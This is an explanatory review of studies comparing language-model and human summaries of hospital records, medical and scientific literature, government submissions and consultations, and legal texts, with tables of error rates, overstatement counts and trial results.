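*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models on radiology reports, patients' questions, hospital progress notes and doctor-patient conversations. The models were adapted to each task by putting example summaries in the prompt or, for some open models, by fine-tuning. GPT-4, with as many examples as its prompt could hold, did best on automatic measures. All eight models are now old, so the ranking is out of date, but the comparison with doctors is still useful.

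Ten physicians compared GPT-4's summaries with those of medical experts without knowing which was which. Five radiologists judged summaries of 100 radiology reports, and five hospital physicians judged summaries of 100 patient questions and 100 sets of progress notes. This part of the study left out the conversations because they were too long. For each pair, the physicians said which summary captured more of the important information, which contained less false information and which contained less unimportant information. They preferred GPT-4's summary in 36% of their answers and the expert's in 19%, and judged the two equal in 45%.

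GPT-4's summaries scored higher on completeness even though the two sets of summaries were about the same length. But the source texts were very short. Radiology findings averaged between 52 and 160 tokens, depending on the dataset, and progress notes averaged about 1,000. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the summaries would compare for a hospital stay that produces hundreds of pages of records.

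Van Veen and colleagues also counted the summaries that contained each of three kinds of error:

| Error | GPT-4 | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting something ambiguous | 6% | 9% |
| Changing a fact | 2% | 4% |
| Adding information that the source does not support | 5% | 12% |

One patient wrote about "diabetes and neuropathy" (nerve damage). GPT-4 kept the phrase, while the expert changed it to "diabetic neuropathy", which assumes that the diabetes caused the nerve damage. In another case, a physician noticed an unsupported mention of a urinary tract infection in a summary and assumed the model had invented it, but the expert had written that summary.

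The last row of the table may be unfair to the experts. The radiologists who wrote the original summaries had seen the scans, and the doctors who wrote the problem lists had treated the patients, so some of what they added may have been true even though it wasn't in the text GPT-4 received. Van Veen and colleagues told the raters to ignore references to earlier scans, but that covers only one kind of addition.

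For a safety analysis, physicians re-examined 71 pairs in which one summary was more complete or more correct, and judged what harm might result if a hospital used the worse one. Van Veen and colleagues counted all the other pairs as harmless. The expert summaries scored worse than GPT-4's on both the extent of possible harm (22% against 16%) and its likelihood (14% against 12%). The second difference is small, but neither difference suggests that replacing the experts' summaries with GPT-4's would have made patients less safe.

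### Emergency visits

GPT-4 looks much worse in a study of longer summaries. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covers 100 visits to a San Francisco emergency department between 2012 and 2023. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, while 42% contained hallucinations, 47% left out relevant clinical information, and 10% contained inaccuracies.

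These figures don't contradict Van Veen and colleagues' results, because nobody checked doctors' summaries of the same visits in the same way. Doctors' summaries might also be free of errors only a third of the time. The summaries that were checked had several sections, including the patient's history, the physical examination and the treatment plan, and a longer document has more places for an error.

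The errors were mostly minor, averaging 0.57 on a scale of potential harm that went up to 7. Only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan, while omissions were most common in the history and examination, so a doctor checking a draft could look for different errors in different sections.

A newer study, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), does include doctors' summaries. It examined the "one-liner", a single sentence in which an emergency physician sums up a patient's history and reason for the visit. One might read "67-year-old man with heart failure, in hospital last month for pneumonia, now with chest pain". GPT-4o wrote one-liners for 99 visits, and emergency physicians compared them with the doctors' originals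 without knowing the source of each.

The physicians preferred GPT-4o's sentence for 50 visits and the original for 38, and rated the two equal for 11. With ties split evenly, that gives GPT-4o a win rate of 56%, which could be due to chance. Its lead was clearer on the separate scores, each out of 5:

| Summaries | Accuracy | Completeness | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.18 | 3.69 | 3.88 |
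| Emergency physicians | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.21 |

The largest gap is in accuracy, which is odd because the original writers had met the patients. This may be because the raters checked accuracy using the material available to GPT-4o, which was the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with notes from an earlier hospital stay. The original physicians could also have learned things by talking to the patient that the raters had no way to confirm. Golchini and colleagues left out 12 visits where the physician's sentence gave a different main complaint from the one in GPT-4o's prompt, but smaller details from the conversation could still have lowered the physicians' scores.

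Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4o often described events from the earlier stay as if they belonged to the new visit. Golchini and colleagues corrected this by adding three physicians' one-liners from similar cases.

### Discharge summaries

A discharge summary records a patient's diagnosis, treatment and next steps for whoever takes over their care. In three studies that compared human and model versions, the newer models had larger leads over the human writers, but the studies differ too much in design to establish a trend.

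The earliest of the three, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), used 100 hospital stays of three to six days. According to NEJM Journal Watch, GPT-4 wrote new summaries, and 22 physicians reviewed these and the originals without knowing which were which. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports no significant difference in overall quality. GPT-4's summaries were more concise and coherent, but less comprehensive.

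*Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison in London. Yesil (2026) gives its main results in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*. Practising physicians checked 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, against the full patient records from five sites. They were 22.2 percentage points more likely to approve a summary with few or no edits if GPT-4o mini had written it.

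The physicians also scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information. The table shows how often each part of the summary scored 3 or higher:

| Part of the summary | GPT-4o mini | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Requested actions and plans | 26.8% | 51.5% |

About half of the clinicians' plans reached this level, which suggests either that routine discharge summaries are poor or that a score of 3 covers fairly modest risks. Either way, the model did better than the clinicians, by the widest margin on plans, where Kornblith's study had found hallucinations and inaccuracies most common. The prompt, which clinicians helped to design, may partly explain this. Designing prompts can take a lot of preparation. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, researchers at a group of five hospitals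 in northwest London developed a set of template prompts on 43 hospital stays before testing it on nine others.

Half of the patients in the London trial stayed for three days or less. Researchers at Stony Brook University in New York studied longer stays, using a newer model, GPT-5.2. According to Spangler's Newsday report, *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (2026), physicians who compared summaries of 60 cases preferred the model's 95% of the time. They found its summaries easier to understand, explain to patients and use in follow-up care, and judged that it had left out fewer clinically relevant facts.

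Liu and colleagues found that people's lead over models grew with the length of scientific papers, but doctors did not do better on long hospital stays. This may be because the people who wrote those papers already knew the material, whereas a hospital doctor may have to find it all in the record. Rachel Wong, one of the Stony Brook researchers, told Newsday that going through weeks or months of reports could take hours.

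The Stony Brook reviewers found no significant difference in potential harm, although they strongly preferred the model's summaries. Sixty cases are too few to measure rare errors well. If 10% of the doctors' summaries and 5% of the model's contained something dangerous, the reviewers would find about six dangerous summaries from the doctors and three from the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

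Both of these studies were retrospective, meaning that the model summarised old cases and no patient's care depended on the result.

### What doctors know that the notes do not contain

A discharge summary only partly summarises the earlier notes, because the doctor also records decisions about medicines and follow-up that may not appear in them. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, measured how much of the document this affects, using 200 stays from a public collection of hospital records.

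They had a language model split each discharge summary into separate facts. For each fact, the same model then decided whether the earlier notes supported it, and whether the other summary of the same stay contained it. Dua and colleagues compared the physicians' summaries with those of two models, the general-purpose Llama 3.3 and the medically specialised Med42, each with 70 billion parameters:

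| Summaries | Facts in total | Supported by the earlier notes |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 33,522 | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 10,417 | 65.4% |
| Med42 | 11,900 | 63.5% |

A model that reproduced every supported fact in the physicians' summaries would still miss more than 80% of what the physicians wrote. The unsupported facts might come from a conversation with the patient, a decision on the last day, or a part of the record that the model never received. The study did not check whether these facts were true, so some might be wrong.

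The 18.8% is probably too low. Long notes had to be split into pieces for the checking model, and a fact counted as supported only if a single piece fully supported it. A doctor's conclusion that a patient had an infection, based on a fever on Monday and a blood test on Thursday, would count as unsupported if the two notes were in different pieces. The rule therefore penalises combining information, which is part of a summariser's job. It would also affect the models' summaries, but they still scored far higher on this measure.

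The models also left out most of the supported facts in the physicians' summaries. Llama's summaries contained 33% of those facts, and Med42's contained 43%. Both models included thousands of other supported facts that the physicians had left out. Some of those could be useful, so although the study shows that models and physicians select different facts, it doesn't show that the physicians' selections are always better.

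Studies that rate summaries against the record alone are therefore likely to undervalue those written by doctors. A reviewer who has only the notes can see that a doctor left out a scan, but can't tell whether a change of medicine mentioned only in the summary is correct. The next doctor to see the patient might find that change the most useful information in the summary.

### Drafts in use

Hospitals mostly want a model to write a draft for a doctor to correct. Stanford tried this with MedAgentBrief. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a 10-week pilot in which 11 hospital physicians used the system, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), the physicians used its text in their final notes for 57% of 384 discharges, and the main concern was missing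 details.

Stanford University (2026) reports that physicians who corrected drafted summaries thought they were saving more than 10 minutes per summary, but time logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. The researchers think that correcting a draft felt like less work than starting from nothing, which would also fit the drop in the physicians' burnout scores. Nobody reported severe harm, but the physicians checked the drafts, so this doesn't show that unchecked drafts would have been safe.

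A small randomised trial in Japan did not find a clear time saving either. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* assigned 21 physicians in an eye department to edit a model's drafts or write from scratch, and 17 finished. Editing saved an average of 59 seconds per discharge summary, but the range of uncertainty ran from about 150 seconds saved to 32 seconds lost. Referral letters took longer with a draft.

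### Medical literature

Specialists have done better at summarising research. In Lozano and colleagues' study, published in June 2026, headache specialists preferred summaries by fellow specialists to those of three models, but did not score the human summaries significantly higher than Sonnet's.

The nearly equal scores for correctness hide different kinds of mistakes. Each summary started with 10 points, and raters took off one for each flaw. Specialists lost an average of 0.86 points and Sonnet 0.88. Lozano and colleagues give the deductions for some types of flaw, and subtraction gives the rest:

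| Points lost for | Specialists | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the literature | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Unsupported content or citations | 0.68 | 0.30 |

Sonnet lost about three times as many points as the specialists for misreading papers, while the specialists lost more for content or citations that raters considered made up. The specialists may have relied on memory, or made claims from their own clinical experience that a rater couldn't trace to a paper. Misreadings are harder to catch than wrong references, because the reader has to study the paper instead of just looking up the reference.

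Raters preferred the specialists' summaries even though a headache specialist had helped to refine the models' prompts, which asked for stronger types of evidence and for the names and doses of medicines. But the models saw only abstracts, which often leave out such details.

Raters most often said they had recognised the specialist's summary by its focus, followed by its completeness and choice of references. In a few cases they noticed typing or grammar errors, or a false statement that the summary was a systematic review. Raters chose Sonnet's summary in nine of the 18 wrong guesses and Llama's in only two.

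People had no clear advantage in two studies with a simpler task. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) compared short notes that people and ChatGPT wrote on 15 papers. It found no significant difference in errors or in how well the notes captured the main points. ChatGPT was better at placing a paper in its wider context, while people wrote shorter notes (90 words on average, against 111) that were somewhat easier to read.

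With only 15 papers, the study could have missed a real difference in errors. It also used a ChatGPT version from 2024 or earlier, so the result is partly out of date. ChatGPT's advantage in providing context is still notable, because context usually comes from outside the paper, and people are often better at adding it.

As its title indicates, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a similar result for a consensus statement on rehabilitation after knee injuries. A consensus statement already contains the experts' agreed view, so the summariser does not have to search for papers or decide which of two conflicting trials to trust. A specialist therefore has less to add than in Lozano and colleagues' study.

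### Why records and literature may give different results

One reason is that the doctors wrote under very different conditions. Hospital doctors write discharge summaries between other duties, sometimes in as little as 15 minutes. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* notes that these documents are often incomplete or inconsistent, partly because of time pressure. The headache specialists were experienced authors of review articles, and each wrote on a single question for colleagues to judge. If they had written between patients, Sonnet's summaries might have been judged better than theirs.

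The comparison with rushed doctors is still fair, because a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how the model's summaries compare with the ones its doctors write now. But the result doesn't show that models understand patient records better than doctors do, since a doctor with a free hour might write a much better summary.

Omissions can also do more harm in summaries of patient records than in literature reviews. If a discharge summary doesn't mention a new prescription for a blood thinner, the patient's regular doctor might unknowingly prescribe a painkiller that raises the risk of bleeding. If a literature review leaves out one of six trials that all agree, the advice stays the same. Reviewers of patient records therefore have good reason to reward completeness, and models don't tire when processing long records.

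However, models don't always leave out less than people do. GPT-4 was less comprehensive than doctors in the San Francisco study of discharge summaries, and missing details were the main concern at Stanford. The Stony Brook result may be largely due to the newer model or to the long hospital stays, which made it hard for a person to find everything.

Knowledge from outside the source probably matters most. The headache specialists could use what they had learned in practice, and their raters knew enough to recognise its value. In the studies of patient records, the doctor's extra knowledge was about one patient whom the raters had never met. Adding such knowledge could raise a specialist's ratings in one study and lower a hospital doctor's in another. Researchers could measure this by asking the doctors who later treated each patient to rate the discharge summary, since those doctors would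 find out whether the additions were correct and useful.

### Differences between models on medical text

Model families differed in most of these studies, but they had usually been prepared differently too. Van Veen and colleagues fine-tuned open models on the same radiology reports and still found differences. Google's FLAN-T5, with 2.7 billion parameters, beat three larger models: Llama 2 and Vicuna, with 7 billion each, and FLAN-UL2, a related model with 20 billion.

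GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did far better than the others once they had enough examples in the prompt. This is weak evidence about differences between model families, because the models could not all take the same number of examples. FLAN-T5 could take only 512 tokens of input, while GPT-4 could take 32,768. Van Veen and colleagues also chose the examples that most resembled each new case, so a longer prompt gave GPT-4 more relevant examples to follow.

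Extra medical training did not reliably improve summaries. Med-Alpaca, a version of the Alpaca model trained further on medical questions and answers, summarised clinical text worse than Alpaca did. Van Veen and colleagues conclude that adapting a model to a subject is different from adapting it to a task.

Dua and colleagues found more mixed results. They scored how far each model's summaries overlapped with the physicians', counting only supported facts, with 1 meaning complete overlap. Llama 3.3 and Med42 had similar scores (0.255 and 0.236) but different strengths. Med42's summaries contained more of the physicians' supported facts, while a larger share of Llama's supported facts matched something the physicians had written (48%, against 36% for Med42). A hospital might prefer Med42 if it worries most about omissions, or Llama if it wants shorter drafts.

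In *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries*, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one example in its prompt came closest to the physicians' summaries. The open models, Mistral and Llama 2, often repeated themselves or invented information, and they still did worse after fine-tuning. All of these models are old, and the study mainly measured similarity to physicians' summaries from the same collection of records that Dua and colleagues used. If most of the facts in those summaries aren't in the notes, a model could score higher by guessing what doctors usually write. However, a clinical expert separately judged the commercial models' summaries to be useful in practice.

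Differences within a family can also be large. In Kornblith's study, 33% of GPT-4's summaries were free of errors, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5's.

Lozano and colleagues made the fairest comparison of recent model families on medical text, because all three models used the same system for finding and summarising papers. Specialists rated Sonnet's summaries the most useful of the three and Llama 3.1's the least. The models also chose which papers were relevant, so some of this gap may come from choosing better papers rather than summarising them better.

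The choice of model may matter much less on easier tasks. *ai beats physicians after visit* (2026), a blog's copy of a Medscape news report, describes a study of the summaries that patients receive after an appointment. Sonu Subudhi, a physician who reviewed the study for Medscape, was most struck that a very small version of Google's Gemma performed about as well as Microsoft Copilot, which used GPT-4. A hospital could run a model that small on its own computers, without sending patients' data to an outside company.

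## Scientific papers, law and government documents

A summary can contain no invented facts and still claim more than its source does. In one trial, weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and a doctor could easily read it as advice.

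### Overstated findings

This example comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, in which Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for overstatement. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text as generalised if its account of the results made a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action.

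Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 were already generalised. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of them were, first after a plain request and then, for some models, after a request that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
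| Llama 2 | 51 | – |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

The three Claude models stayed closest to the abstracts, and none differed from them by a statistically significant amount, but Claude's count doubled between version 2 and version 3.7. A model's version mattered about as much as its family. The two Llama models differed by 38 summaries, and the oldest Llama and Claude models differed by 32.

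Newer models tended to overstate findings more than older ones, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that training on raters' preferences causes the overstatement, since raters may like a confident, general answer better than a hedged one, but they did not test this.

Asking for accuracy backfired for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Making the models' word choice less random worked better. At the least random setting, the odds of a generalised summary were 76% lower than at a setting thought to be typical of ChatGPT, but many chat products don't let users change this setting.

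The measure depends heavily on tense. For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee counted the summaries that generalised a restricted abstract and, separately, those that changed the past tense to the present. The two counts are identical for every model and prompt. With the plain request, for example, both are 41 for GPT-4 Turbo and 10 for Claude 2. Many readers would see no difference in one of the study's examples, where the abstract said that coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind and the summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them.

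If tense decides most cases, some of the gap between models reflects their default style, and a user might close that part by asking for the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend that developers add this instruction automatically. Grawitch argues more broadly in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose.

Besides the problem with tense, 51 of the 200 summaries GPT-4 Turbo wrote in response to the plain request replaced a specific or quantified claim with one about a whole category. For example, "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could mean that they do so for everyone, for most people or for a few. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople, scientists and models interpret sentences of this kind differently.

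### Overstatement by people and by models

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with NEJM Journal Watch's expert summaries of the 100 medical articles. The expert summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of being generalised were 4.85 times as high for a model's summary as for an expert's.

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds that are 4.85 times as high can mean a smaller difference in percentages. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalised, their odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. The models' odds would then be 4.85 times that, or 1.21, which corresponds to about 55% of their summaries. That is less than three times the experts' 20%, although Peters and Chin-Yee describe the result in their abstract as "nearly five times more likely".

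The odds also varied widely around this average. They were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo as for the experts when the researchers used the model directly, and 3 to 6.5 times as high in three runs through the ChatGPT website. They were about 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek. Four of the six sets of summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, which lowered the average. The comparison did not include the Claude family, whose summaries of abstracts were the most cautious.

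The experts were writing for other doctors, and top medical journals commonly report results in the past tense. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office that wants attention for its research might overstate findings much more often.

### The press team at *Science*

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) publishes *Science* and several related journals. Each week, its press team sends reporters 250- to 350-word summaries of about five new papers. Starting around December 2023, the team spent a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write these summaries and comparing its work with their own.

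Abigail Eisenstadt, the writer who led the trial, described it in interviews with The Last Word on Nothing (*Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases*, 2025) and Grammar Girl (*What a 'Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*). The team chose about 64 papers that it had already covered, including some with heavy jargon, human subjects or a controversial topic. ChatGPT summarised each paper in response to three prompts, one of which followed the team's template. The writer who had covered the paper then rated its summaries on how compelling they were and whether they could be sent to reporters. The average ratings were between 2 and 3 out of 5.

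The writers complained most about missing context and exaggeration. ChatGPT called so many studies "groundbreaking" that the team changed the prompt to forbid the word. When the team asked for one summary of two related papers, ChatGPT covered only one. Another summary was so far off that the writer asked whether ChatGPT had received the right paper.

Eisenstadt was most alarmed by a headline ChatGPT suggested for a paper that had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia: "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". A correlation doesn't show causation. Peters and Chin-Yee's method would flag this headline because it is in the present tense, but it would pass "Childhood obesity increased schizophrenia risk", which also implies causation. Their figures therefore don't measure one of the more serious ways to overstate a finding.

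ChatGPT did much better on review articles. According to Eisenstadt, this is because a review's author has already interpreted the research, so the model only has to restate it.

The raters knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and had written the competing versions themselves, which is an obvious weakness of the trial. They may also have worried about their jobs. Eisenstadt chose this design partly to save time and partly because a writer who had read the paper would notice if a summary omitted the fact that the subjects were mice. But someone else could have read the papers and judged the summaries blind.

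The prompts contained no example summaries, although examples had greatly improved some older models' news summaries. The team also didn't test any models trained to reason before answering. The ratings are good evidence that ChatGPT in 2024, with simple prompts, would not have saved this team much work. Eisenstadt says that checking for an error like the one about schizophrenia would have meant reading the whole paper.

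### One-sentence summaries

Researchers write very short summaries for one another. In some journals, researchers who write review articles add a sentence to certain bibliography entries to explain what the cited paper showed. For *Not too long do read*, researchers collected over 35,000 of these comments, mostly on biology and medicine. They gave five open-weight models each paper's abstract, the length of the human comment and five examples to follow.

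Several researchers had commented on some of the papers, so the study could measure how closely people's comments matched one another as well as how closely the models matched them. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. METEOR also accepts synonyms and rewards a summary for covering more of the reference's words. BERTScore and MoverScore compare the meanings of words:

| Summaries | Average words | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | METEOR | MoverScore |
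|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | 25 | 0.273 | 0.882 | 0.216 | 0.564 |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 0.263 | 0.882 | 0.222 | 0.566 |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 0.246 | 0.877 | 0.209 | 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 0.238 | 0.872 | 0.249 | 0.556 |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 0.223 | 0.859 | 0.226 | 0.549 |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 0.227 | 0.870 | 0.213 | 0.558 |

Comparing the researchers' comments with one another gave the highest scores on ROUGE-1 and, by less than 0.001, on BERTScore. Gemma 3 scored higher than the researchers on the other two measures, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest METEOR score. *Not too long do read* suggests that both models pick out the same main points as experts.

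Gemma provides stronger evidence than DeepSeek-R1 that a model's summaries can resemble researchers' summaries, because it kept close to the requested length and still matched the researchers about as well as they matched one another. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than twice as many words as the researchers, which gave it more chances to include what they had mentioned. But nobody rated the summaries, and a sentence can share most of its words with an expert's while stating the opposite finding.

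The models' summaries were also harder to read. A formula that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs gave the researchers' comments 15.3, the original abstracts 16.2 and the models' summaries between 18.1 and 23.8. The formula measures only word and sentence length, not whether a specialist would find a summary clear. The researchers also used more words that were not in the abstract (46%, against 33% to 40% for the models). Some of those words may have come from the full papers, which the models were not given.

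All five models had the same examples, but their summaries averaged between 29 and 153 words. Qwen3's average was high because a few of its summaries ran to thousands of words. The version of DeepSeek-R1 in the study was a Llama 3 model that DeepSeek had trained further on answers from its own larger model. *Not too long do read* credits this training with making it better than the newer Llama 4. When the summaries were compared with the researchers' comments, though, its only clear lead over Llama 4 was on METEOR, where its longer summaries probably helped.

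### Reviews of research for government

Officials often need a summary of many studies on one question, so the summariser also has to find the studies. In 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research group, had two researchers separately review research on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI, and the other used several AI tools, then checked and edited their output.

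Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, report that the AI-assisted review took 23% less time than the human-only review. But officials at the two departments involved thought the human researcher's first draft was stronger. According to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025), revisions took 27.5 hours for the AI-assisted review and 18.25 hours for the human-only review, which offset some of the time AI saved on the first draft.

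The two reviews had only four references in common. Another 16 appeared only in the human review and 18 only in the AI-assisted one, yet two of the three conclusions in each were similar. Two people working without AI might also have chosen different papers. With only one review of each kind, the effect of the tools can't be separated from the habits of the two researchers. A third researcher working without AI would have given some idea of how much people differ.

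Avis et al. (2026) got a similar result in a broader test of chatbots, AI research assistants and software for systematic reviews, which covered 19 pieces of work for a programme that supplies evidence on development and diplomacy. They found the tools promising for the early stages of research but of limited use for complex questions with several parts.

### The Australian trial

One of the best-known tests in which a model did worse than people came from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's financial services regulator. In January and February 2024, it paid Amazon Web Services to test how well a model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The testers chose Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and ten ASIC staff summarised the same submissions from similar instructions.

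Five other staff members then assessed the summaries without knowing that AI had written any of them. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, which quotes press coverage of the trial, they scored each summary on coherence, length, references to ASIC, references to regulation, and how well it identified the submission's recommendations. The human summaries scored higher on every criterion, and Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) gives the totals as 61 out of 75 (81%) for the human summaries and 35 (47%) for Llama 2.

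At least two of the five criteria test whether the summariser can find every mention of a topic in a long document, and the staff were especially far ahead on references to ASIC. Llama 2 can process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, which seriously limits this kind of search. Newer models can process far more, so this part of the gap is the least likely to have lasted.

Other complaints were more about judgement. The New Zealand news site interest.co.nz quotes the assessors at length in an article about the trial. One summary opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, which was not the focus of the inquiry or the submission. Another listed recommendations from an attachment as if the submission had made them. Where a submission didn't mention ASIC, the human summariser said so, while Llama 2 added analysis that wasn't in the document.

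ASIC's chair told a parliamentary committee that the model's summaries were bland but not misleading. However, Amazon's draft report describes incorrect and misleading information in some of them. The assessors generally thought using the summaries could create more work, because staff would have to check them against the originals.

The trial covered only five submissions, and the testers had a week to improve the prompts. Amazon noted that promising new models came out during the trial. Three of the assessors said afterwards that they had suspected AI was involved, which may have affected their scores. The staff who wrote summaries also worked at ASIC and knew what their colleagues would want, an advantage that tuning could not have given Llama 2. The result is strong evidence against using Llama 2 for this job, but it gives little indication of how a current model would perform.

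### Later tests in the British government

AI has done better in more recent public-sector tests, but most of them tested an easier task than writing a summary. The British government's Consult tool sorts the public's responses to a consultation into themes. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* describes its use on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results.

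The government compared the themes Consult assigned to responses with those assigned by two groups of experienced reviewers, using the F score, which balances precision and recall as in ROUGE. If a reviewer files a response under "leaks" and "bills", and Consult files it under "leaks" and "sewage", they share one of their two themes, so the F score is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 2), or 0.5. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other.

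The announcement also says that Consult agreed with at least one group almost 83% of the time, whereas the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is unfair to the reviewers, because Consult had two chances to match on each response and each group had only one. A third group of people would probably have scored well above 55% by the same rule. The F scores are better evidence and show a much smaller lead.

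In December 2025, the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* reached a similar conclusion about a tool built with the Alan Turing Institute. Part of that evaluation was blind, but in another part reviewers could see and correct the tool's first attempt, which might have influenced their decisions and made the tool look more accurate.

Sorting responses into themes does not involve much of what went wrong in Australia. A tool can correctly file a response under "regulation" without identifying what change the respondent wants or how important that change is.

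A planning trial came closer to real summarising. The University of Liverpool built a model called PlanAI for planners in Cambridge and trained it on 15 years of local consultation data. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) reports that PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes, about 70 times faster than the 18.5 hours needed by hand. It praises the clear breakdown of themes in PlanAI's reports but gives no scores for the PlanAI or manual summaries, so it is much stronger evidence about speed than about quality.

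Saving time on summaries may not make an office more productive. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* describes a three-month pilot at the Department for Business and Trade in late 2024. Copilot sped up summaries of meetings and reports, but the quality of its work varied a lot between tasks, and the department found no definitive evidence that overall productivity rose.

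### Legal documents

Overstatement can be especially harmful in law, where a decision may depend on narrow facts. For example, a court might order a landlord to pay damages for ignoring three written complaints about a gas leak. A summary that says "Landlords must pay damages if they ignore complaints" states a much broader rule, and a tenant who relied on it could lose in court. Peters and Chin-Yee's approach could be adapted to judgments, but tense would be a poor sign of overstatement because lawyers normally state rules in the present tense. Researchers would have to count how often summaries drop conditions, such as the complaints being in writing.

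A model can also get a legal concept wrong. In the Australian trial, one of Llama 2's summaries treated legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, as a conflict of interest. It then repeated the same points as calls for more regulation. Readers who needed the summary because they didn't know the law would probably miss the confusion over privilege, though someone who knew the law would spot it at once.

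Of the five kinds of text in Liu and colleagues' study, people had their largest lead in informativeness on EU legislation. The official summaries of those laws follow a set pattern, which makes it fairly clear what a good one should contain. A lawyer summarising a judgment for a client instead has to pick out the parts that affect that client. People's lead might be larger on that task, because the lawyer knows the client, or smaller if a model's user can describe the client's situation in the prompt.

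*ExpertLongBench* (2025) tests specialist writing with a method that could suit summaries of court judgments. It covers 11 tasks from nine fields, some of which require answers of more than 5,000 tokens. For each task, experts wrote or approved a list of what the answer should contain. The scoring method extracts the information for each item from both the model's answer and the reference answer.

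For the case about the gas leak, the list might include the parties, the landlord's conduct, the court's order and the conditions that led to it. A summary that stated the order correctly but left out the complaints would lose credit for that item, and a reader could see exactly what was missing. The omission might hardly change its ROUGE score. But the method still depends on the reference, so a model would lose no credit for omitting the complaints if the human writer had omitted them too.

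There is little evidence on how model families compare in law. After training on the same Icelandic legal summaries, Llama 2 and the much smaller GPT-SW3 had almost the same ROUGE-L score, but both scores were low. Lawyers could check the two models' summaries against a list of this kind to see whether the models had become equally good or were missing different things.

### Differences from news and medicine

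As in news and medicine, people rephrase more than models do in these fields, and specialists do well when they know what their readers need. The press writers knew what reporters would ask, and ASIC's staff knew why the agency wanted the summaries. But the models in both trials are old, so the results are better evidence of why people had an advantage than of how large it is now.

Language models did well at summarising hospital records but not the Australian inquiry submissions. This may be entirely because Llama 2, the model used on the submissions, was much weaker than the GPT models that did well in hospitals. But the tasks also differed. A model can summarise a hospital record better than a busy doctor by missing fewer facts, even if it shows little judgement. An inquiry submission makes an argument, so a summary that lists its details without its main point is of little use.

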